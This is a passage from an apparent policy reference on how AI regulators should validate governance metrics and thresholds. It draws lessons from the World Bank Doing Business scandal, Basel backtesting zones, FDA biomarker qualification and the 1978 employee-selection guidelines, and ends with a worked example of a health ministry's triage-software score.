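A binding or influential score also gives people a reason to pressure whoever calculates it. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how favourable their regulations were to business, and governments cared a lot about their rank. China came 78th in the 2017 edition and complained that this didn't reflect its reforms. In the final draft of the 2018 edition, it fell to 85th. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase in which China was expected to play a key role.

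The bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that senior staff first looked for a change of method that would raise China's ranking. Adding Hong Kong's data would have raised China to 70th, but they rejected this for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, instead of an average, would have raised other countries too.

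A small group then looked for data points that someone could reasonably question and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

Each of these changes might have seemed acceptable on its own. One gave China more credit for a law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. The problem was that staff saw the rank first and then looked for reasons to change it. Index builders' usual sensitivity analysis wouldn't detect this, because it tests the method and assumes that nobody has manipulated the data.

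The investigators found similar problems in the 2020 edition. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, and lowered Azerbaijan's by nearly two points. A few weeks before publication, they also rushed in a change of method that hurt Azerbaijan. Meanwhile, the bank was selling advice to Saudi Arabia, some of it on subjects the report scored. Raters of AI companies can face a milder version of this conflict, as SaferAI did when it scored a framework it had helped G42 write.

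Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive in 2017, disagreed with the findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The World Bank (2020) had already published corrections for four countries, and the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report after the investigation.

Machen and colleagues recommend written procedures, routine outside audits and keeping the rankings within the team until they are final. A regulator could also record whether each late change helps or hurts a country. Honest corrections should help and hurt a given country about equally often. Three helpful changes in a row would then happen by chance one time in eight, which proves little, but ten in a row would happen about one time in 1,000.

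### How the Basel backtest works

Banking has a good method for continuing checks. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, described it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank's model estimates its value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The bank then compares this estimate with its actual result, and a larger loss is called an exception.

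Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the last 250 trading days. A sound model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions puts the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly k is

(250 choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k).

For zero to four exceptions, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A sound model therefore has a 10.8% chance of landing outside the green zone just through bad luck. The Basel Committee also calculated the results for worse models:

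| Days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still passes 44% of the time. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would flag most bad models without also flagging many good ones.

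The consequences also increase with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, effective from 2023, sets the multiplier for a bank's capital requirement at 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone (formerly yellow) and 2.00 in the red zone. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% and ten raise it by a third, the same proportions as in 1996. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model.

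Mild consequences for a yellow result make sense because false alarms accumulate. Over five separate years, a sound model has a 44% chance of at least one year-end count outside the green zone, and counting quarterly raises that chance.

### What AI regulators can copy

The treatment of missing data is the most useful detail to copy. If a bank can't calculate its result or its value at risk for a day, that day counts as an exception. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes nothing usually faces no penalty.

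Banks also have less to gain from misreporting their risk. Overstating it to avoid exceptions forces a bank to hold more capital, and understating it leads to more exceptions. An AI company that exaggerates its safety faces no similar penalty unless somebody checks.

The counting method works well for AI when failures are frequent and easy to define. In the earlier example of software that screens job applications, an employer failed if its software wrongly rejected more than a tenth of qualified applicants. Suppose recruiters recheck 250 qualified applicants a year. They would find 25 errors on average if the error rate were 10%. The Committee's rule for setting zones would start the yellow zone at 33 errors and the red zone at 44. Software with a 10% error rate would leave the green zone about 6% of the time, while software with a 15% error rate would stay in it about 19% of the time.

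Severe AI failures are much rarer. Suppose a company has 20 deployments, each of which should have a 1% chance of failing in a year. If that figure is right, the company has an 82% chance of a year without failures. If the true risk is 5%, the chance is still 36%, so a year without failures is weak evidence of safety. Collecting 250 yearly results would take more than twelve years, and by then the company would probably have replaced every system. Banks have a similar problem with loans that rarely default, and BIS's *Credit risk* (2026) includes separate guidance on validating models for these.

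Pooling 50 such companies would give 1,000 results a year, enough to test the threshold but not any one company. The failures would also be hard to compare, because the pool might include a wrongful arrest, a data leak and a car crash, whereas trading losses are all measured in money. Many deployments use the same few models, so one fault could cause dozens of failures. The 1996 rules describe a similar problem, in which one sudden market change produces many exceptions.

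The most serious difference is that a regulator that suspends an AI deployment never learns whether it would have failed, so the regulator can't measure false alarms. A bank in the red zone normally keeps trading, so its supervisor can see what happens next. If the possible harm is small and reversible, the AI regulator could randomly choose a few of the deployments it would otherwise suspend and let them run under close supervision.

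Regulators also lack good data on the deployments they allow. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become more sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. There is therefore little evidence on whether pre-release test results still hold once people use the systems.

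The Basel zones have kept the same boundaries since 1996, although the Committee has added tests for individual trading desks. Gasser and colleagues' claim that every metric decays under enough pressure may therefore be too strong. A measure probably lasts longer when it is hard to improve the number without improving what it measures.

### A schedule, triggers and an expiry date

The following schedule might be reasonable for the hiring software. Its numbers are starting points that the regulator should adjust and publish before enforcement begins.

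| When | Check | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement | Archive all scores and list every employer that uses screening software, including exempt ones | An incomplete list |
| Every quarter | Count employers that leave the scope or send no data, and log all changes to scores | More than 5% leave in a year, or late changes mostly favour the same employers |
| Every year | Recheck random decisions by flagged, unflagged and exempt employers | The error rate among unflagged employers doubles |
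| Every year | Have a second team rescore 50 employers without seeing the first scores | Agreement (alpha) falls below 0.80 |
| Immediately | Investigate serious failures and major changes in the software | A serious failure at an employer with a good score |

The regulator should also look for scores that bunch just above the cut-off. If 40 employers score within two points of it, and each is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that 30 or more pass is about 1 in 900. Employers may have made real improvements to reach the cut-off, so the regulator should recheck their decisions before accusing anyone of gaming.

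Gasser and colleagues suggest other warning signs, including sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that improve while real outcomes don't. Another is test material leaking into training data, which OpenAI disclosed had happened with several benchmarks for GPT-4. Shrinking differences can also mean that the weaker systems have improved, so they should lead to a review rather than an automatic change.

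Any change of method should apply only from the first round of scoring after the regulator announces it. That would rule out last-minute changes like the one that hurt Azerbaijan.

Finally, the threshold needs an expiry date, after which it stops binding unless new evidence supports it. The right period depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how quickly the technology changes. In the earlier forward test, 400 employers had 30 failures in two years, or about 15 a year. If the metric caught 12 of 15 failures in the first year, its true sensitivity could be from 52% to 96%. Catching 36 of 45 over three years would narrow that range to about 65% to 90%. Three years therefore seems reasonable for this threshold, with earlier reviews if a trigger occurs. A compute threshold needs a much shorter period because the technology changes quickly.

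An expiry date works only if someone enforces it. Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered tool if its last audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, and others may have ignored the deadline.

The regulator also has to decide what happens when a threshold expires. If every duty ends with it, companies gain by withholding the data needed to renew the threshold. It would be better to end the automatic inspections or suspensions but keep the duties to declare tools and report results, so the regulator can collect evidence for a new threshold.

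## How much evidence each use of a metric should require

A regulator that adopts a threshold, or renews an expired one, has to decide how much evidence is enough. The amount should depend on what happens to those who score badly. US regulators have had to work this out in detail for medical tests and job tests.

### Qualifying a biomarker for one use

A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Drug companies use biomarkers in place of things that are slow or hard to observe, much as regulators use governance metrics.

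Under a 2016 law, the FDA can "qualify" a biomarker, which means accepting that companies and reviewers can rely on it. *Biomarker Qualification*, a nonbinding FDA draft guidance, limits this reliance to a "stated context of use", so the agency isn't declaring the biomarker valid in general.

Suppose the level of a protein usually falls in patients whose cancer is responding to treatment. A company could use the protein to choose 200 patients for a trial. If the protein is misleading, the company wastes some money. But if the company uses it instead of survival to show that its drug works, and the protein is misleading, millions of people could take a useless drug. The second use needs far more evidence, even though the blood test is the same.

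The type and level of evidence the FDA expects for a biomarker depend on the need for it, its context of use, and its benefits and risks. Companies have to show both that the test measures the substance properly (analytical validation) and that the substance is related to the medical outcome (clinical validation). For a governance metric, these roughly correspond to reliability and predictive validity. In its outline for submissions, the FDA also asks for a decision tree showing how the result will be used. Designers of AI metrics should copy this, because a diagram linking scores to consequences would make it easy to spot two conflicting thresholds in the same proposal.

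A biomarker's use can expand as the evidence for it grows. Pink Sheet's *Biomarker Qualification Can Focus On Risks, Benefits, And Expansions* reports that the FDA's draft guidance suggests expanding that use gradually. Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Related to Biomarker Qualification* explains that any drug company can use a qualified biomarker, but only in the context for which it was qualified.

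The system is still changing. Duke-Margolis' *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) finds that the literature already ties the expected evidence to "the level of decision risk", among other things. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* recommends that Congress consider a formal system of risk-based tiers.

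### The 1978 employee-selection guidelines

The closest precedent for scoring people or companies and acting on the result is the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued with three other US agencies. If a hiring test has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group, the guidelines generally expect the employer to show that the test is valid. They accept three kinds of evidence:

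| Evidence | What the employer shows | Example for a typist's job |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Scores predict or correlate with job performance | High scorers later make fewer errors |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of the job | Applicants type a real letter |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for the job | A test of attention to detail |

Content evidence alone can't justify a test of a trait such as judgement or leadership. By the same logic, a regulator could use it to defend a drill in which staff have to switch off an AI system, but not a checklist presented as a measure of "governance maturity". Gathering construct evidence instead is "extensive and arduous", according to the guidelines, and normally includes a criterion study, so the employer still has to look at performance.

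For criterion evidence, the link between scores and performance should generally be statistically significant at the 5% level. In a large sample, even a very weak correlation can meet this standard. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is enough, although it explains only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for "close review" when a test with a weak correlation from a large sample has a large adverse impact. They also warn about picking a few predictors from many, or calculating the best weights from one sample, and suggest cross-validation.

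An employer needs evidence that fits how it uses a test score. Evidence that people who fail the test do badly at the job may justify a pass mark without justifying a ranking of those who pass. Likewise, evidence that AI developers scoring below 40 on a governance metric have more accidents wouldn't show that a developer scoring 80 is safer than one scoring 75.

The guidelines let an employer rely on someone else's study if, among other conditions, the two jobs involve substantially the same major tasks. A regulator following this rule couldn't use a study of hospital software to set a threshold for bank loans. The guidelines also don't accept a test's reputation, its popularity, its seller's credentials or anecdotes about its results in place of evidence. A list of scandals that a metric would supposedly have caught is close to anecdotal evidence.

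An employer has to justify a hiring test because the employer chose it. With an AI metric, though, the regulator chooses the test that the company takes, so the regulator should have the duty to validate it.

### Whether the guidelines still apply

In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued on June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines violate both the Civil Rights Act and the Constitution. Its main objection is that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race.

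The opinion also objects to the work that validation involves. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The opinion didn't repeal anything. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that it lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says the guidelines remain codified and private plaintiffs can still sue. But the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. It still requires hiring practices to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the EEOC plans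 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal has gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC doesn't appear to have finished the repeal.

Designers of AI metrics should therefore not cite the guidelines as settled law. The statistical advice is much safer to use, because the dispute is about when employers must provide this evidence and how much of it. The paperwork for dozens of requirements is a lot for a small employer, but a regulator can validate a metric once for thousands of companies.

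### Four uses and their minimum evidence

The minimums below are this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted them. Each use also requires everything to its left.

| Evidence | Publication | Procurement or voluntary use | Trigger for reporting or closer review | Binding condition or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | A definition and a list of what is left out | Indicators cover what the buyer needs | Score isn't just company size, wealth or model capability | Agreement with an independent measure |
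| Reliability | Ranges under other weights, and scorer agreement | Agreement (alpha) of at least 0.67 | A second scorer for cases near the cut-off | Agreement of at least 0.80 |
| Case selection | Famous failures labelled as illustrations | Failures and non-failures from the buyer's sector | A sample from a full list, scored without hindsight | New cases that arose after the method was frozen |
| Predictive performance | No claim to predict | Any claimed accuracy comes with an interval | Finds more failures than random selection | Forward test that beats a simple baseline, with the risk at the cut-off high enough to justify the action |
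| Error costs | A stated list of unsuitable uses | Cost of a wrong purchase and a wrong rejection | Cost of reviews, including delays | A published cost ratio that justifies the action across a reasonable range |
| Appeal | Correction of factual errors | Bidders see their scores and can reply | A quick way to show that the trigger doesn't apply | An independent and fast appeal, before the penalty unless the danger is urgent |

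A metric is fit only for the highest use at which it meets the requirement in every row, so excellent agreement between scorers can't make up for a missing forward test. Li and colleagues used a similar rule for their benchmark audits. They labelled each of their ten combinations of model and benchmark with the most important problem found, instead of giving it a total score. Three were ineligible, three had an unvalidated scorer, two failed a numerical check and two were only exploratory. A regulator can learn much more from a label like "no forward test yet" than from a validation score of 78%.

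Publishing a ranking requires little evidence because readers can ignore it. But published scores often end up in contracts and laws, so publishers should say which uses their evidence doesn't support.

Procurement requires more evidence because a seller loses a sale. But a buyer has to choose something, and a rough metric may be better than a salesperson's promises. It also matters who supplied the facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. They could rule out significant deception at the highest level, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A government that buys most of a product's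 supply should meet the binding standard, because losing that contract could put the seller out of business.

A metric that triggers a review only has to direct inspectors better than chance, because the inspection will catch many of its mistakes. A ban or a fine has no such second check unless the company appeals. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without giving them influence over the conclusions, and even a ranking should offer companies at least that. A binding threshold needs more, because a company may accept every fact and still have good reason to think the metric doesn't suit its product.

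### Acting before the evidence is in

The best objection to the right-hand column is that the worst harms could happen before anyone can meet its requirements. Suppose 30 advanced models are in use, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster in any year. There would be a disaster about every seven years, so a validator who wanted twelve failures, as many as in the historical replay project's headline test, would have to wait about 80 years.

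*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that policymakers should prize rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS help build that consensus. It accepts that both often emerge slowly and recommends pursuing them aggressively. That is good advice, but regulators still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

People who oppose unvalidated thresholds worry about harmless companies that get flagged and about dangerous ones that don't. The earlier example of 10,000 deployments, of which 1% would fail, can test both sides. A metric with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 1,080 deployments and is right about 90 of them. If the metric is worthless, it might as well pick 1,080 at random, and about 11 of those would fail. The table shows the net benefit of suspending the flagged deployments, with a false alarm costing 1, and compares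 it with suspending everything:

| Cost of a miss | Metric works | Metric is worthless | Suspend everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +810 | −853 | −7,900 |
| 50 | +3,510 | −529 | −4,900 |
| 200 | +17,010 | +1,091 | +10,100 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should be at least 51% confident that the metric works before acting on it. If a miss is 50 times as bad, 13% is enough. This supports people who want to act early, because they need less proof when the harm is more severe.

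At 200 times, though, even random suspensions do more good than harm, so a benefit from suspending deployments isn't evidence that the metric works. Suspending every deployment would be better still, unless the regulator is at least 57% confident that the metric works. The regulator is now using the metric to choose which 8,920 deployments to allow, rather than which to stop. That use requires good evidence, because a regulator relying on a worthless metric would officially approve 89 of the 100 failures.

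Severe risk can therefore justify restrictions before a metric has been validated, but it doesn't make a low-risk score proof of safety. A regulator that believes the risk is severe should apply basic precautions to every deployment and relax them only for those with direct evidence of safety.

### Presumptions, pilots and lighter duties

Most real disputes are less extreme, and several compromises let a regulator act while it collects evidence.

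A rebuttable presumption treats a flagged deployment as dangerous unless its developer shows otherwise. The EU's compute threshold works roughly this way. The rebuttal acts as a second test. Suppose developers rebut the presumption for 80% of the 990 harmless flagged deployments and 20% of the 90 dangerous ones. That leaves 198 false alarms and 72 correct flags, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 27%.

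Wrongful suspensions may fall mostly on small companies, however. Say half of the 990 harmless deployments belong to large companies, which rebut the presumption 95% of the time, and half to small ones, which rebut it 65% of the time because they can't afford the lawyers or the tests. Small companies would then receive 173 of the 198 wrongful suspensions. A presumption works well only if companies can rebut it cheaply and the regulator says beforehand what evidence will count.

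It also matters whom the presumption favours. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that hiring tests are job-related and make the challenger prove that an equally effective alternative exists. The side that has to overcome a presumption loses if evidence is missing, so the burden should fall on whichever side can get that evidence more easily. The regulator can more easily show that its metric works in general, and the developer can more easily show that its own product is an exception.

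In a pilot without penalties, the regulator calculates scores and flags deployments but lets them continue. It can then see how many of the flagged deployments fail. Some people get hurt by systems the metric had correctly flagged, so pilots suit harms that are small or reversible. Pilots also can't show how well the metric resists gaming.

A pilot can also drag on for years. The 1978 guidelines have a useful rule for this, under which an employer may keep using a test that isn't fully validated if the employer already has substantial evidence and a suitable study under way. If the study fails to show validity, the employer can't use the rule as a defence. A regulator could accept a similar risk by announcing in advance that the threshold will lapse if the pilot misses its target.

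Duties to collect data are less burdensome than suspensions and help with every later decision. They should cover unflagged deployments too. The guidelines allow simpler records for employers with up to 100 workers, and let agencies draw an unfavourable inference in some cases where an employer kept no records. Both ideas would suit AI companies. But records alone don't protect anyone, so a regulator that already has direct evidence of danger should do more than require them.

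Finally, a threshold can trigger closer scrutiny and nothing else. If each review takes an official one day, 1,080 flags would take about five staff-years, which many regulators can staff. This is probably the best starting point for most new metrics, but the review has to be light in practice. If a company can't launch until officials finish a six-month review, the review amounts to a suspension and should require as much evidence as one.

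### A decision on one score

In this hypothetical example, a health ministry has a score from 0 to 100 for software that decides which patients need urgent care, and it wants to ban any deployment that scores below 60. A deployment counts as a failure if doctors who recheck random cases find, within a year, that the software missed more than 5% of urgent patients.

| Evidence | What the ministry has | Highest use supported |
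|---|---|---|
| Construct | Indicators match a list of known hazards; correlation of 0.6 with an independent rating and 0.2 with company size | Binding |
| Reliability | Agreement (alpha) of 0.82, and a second scorer near the cut-off | Binding |
| Case selection | A blind sample from a national register, then 300 new deployments | Binding |
| Predictive performance | Flagged 9 of 15 failures and 43 of 285 non-failures among the new deployments | Review |
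| Error costs | A miss is 10 times as bad as a needless ban | Review |
| Appeal | A written reply within 60 days | Review |

This is much better evidence than most AI metrics have. The score also beats a simple baseline. Flagging the same number of deployments by whether the vendor had published a clinical study would have caught 7 of the 15 failures.

With a cost ratio of 10, a ban makes sense when the risk of failure is above 1/11, or 9.1%. Nine of the 52 flagged deployments failed, which is 17%, so the ban seems to pass. But the average hides a large difference:

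| Score | Deployments | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| 50 to 59 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| 60 or more | 248 | 6 | 2% |

Banning the 30 deployments in the middle group would prevent two failures, worth 20 false alarms, but would cause 28. The ministry would do better to allow these deployments. A cut-off of 50 looks much better, since even the lower 95% limit on the failure rate in the lowest group is 14%.

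The ministry found the cutoff of 50 by looking at the results, so it should register 50 as a candidate and test it on next year's deployments before switching to it. If 22 of them score below 50 again, at least six would have to fail for the lower limit to exceed 9.1%. If the true failure rate is 32%, the chance of six or more failures is about 75%. The expected-cost rule needs only a best estimate, but some margin is reasonable when the state bans a product, particularly as vendors will start trying to game the score.

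The ministry should also check which vendors the score flags by mistake. Suppose it flagged 26 of 95 harmless deployments from small vendors (27%) and 17 of 190 from large ones (9%). One likely cause is an indicator that rewards long documentation. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer choosing between two tests that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. The ministry can likewise recalculate the score without that indicator and use the new version in next year's test if it predicts failures about as well.

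So the ministry should reject the ban at 60. It can use the cut-off of 60 now to decide which deployments to review, as long as the review doesn't delay their launch. It can also require every vendor to supply random cases for rechecking. It should keep the power to stop any deployment, whatever its score, when doctors find direct evidence that the software is missing urgent patients. If the cut-off of 50 passes its test, the ministry can make it binding for three years, once it has published a range for the cost ratio and set up an independent appeal that takes days instead of months.
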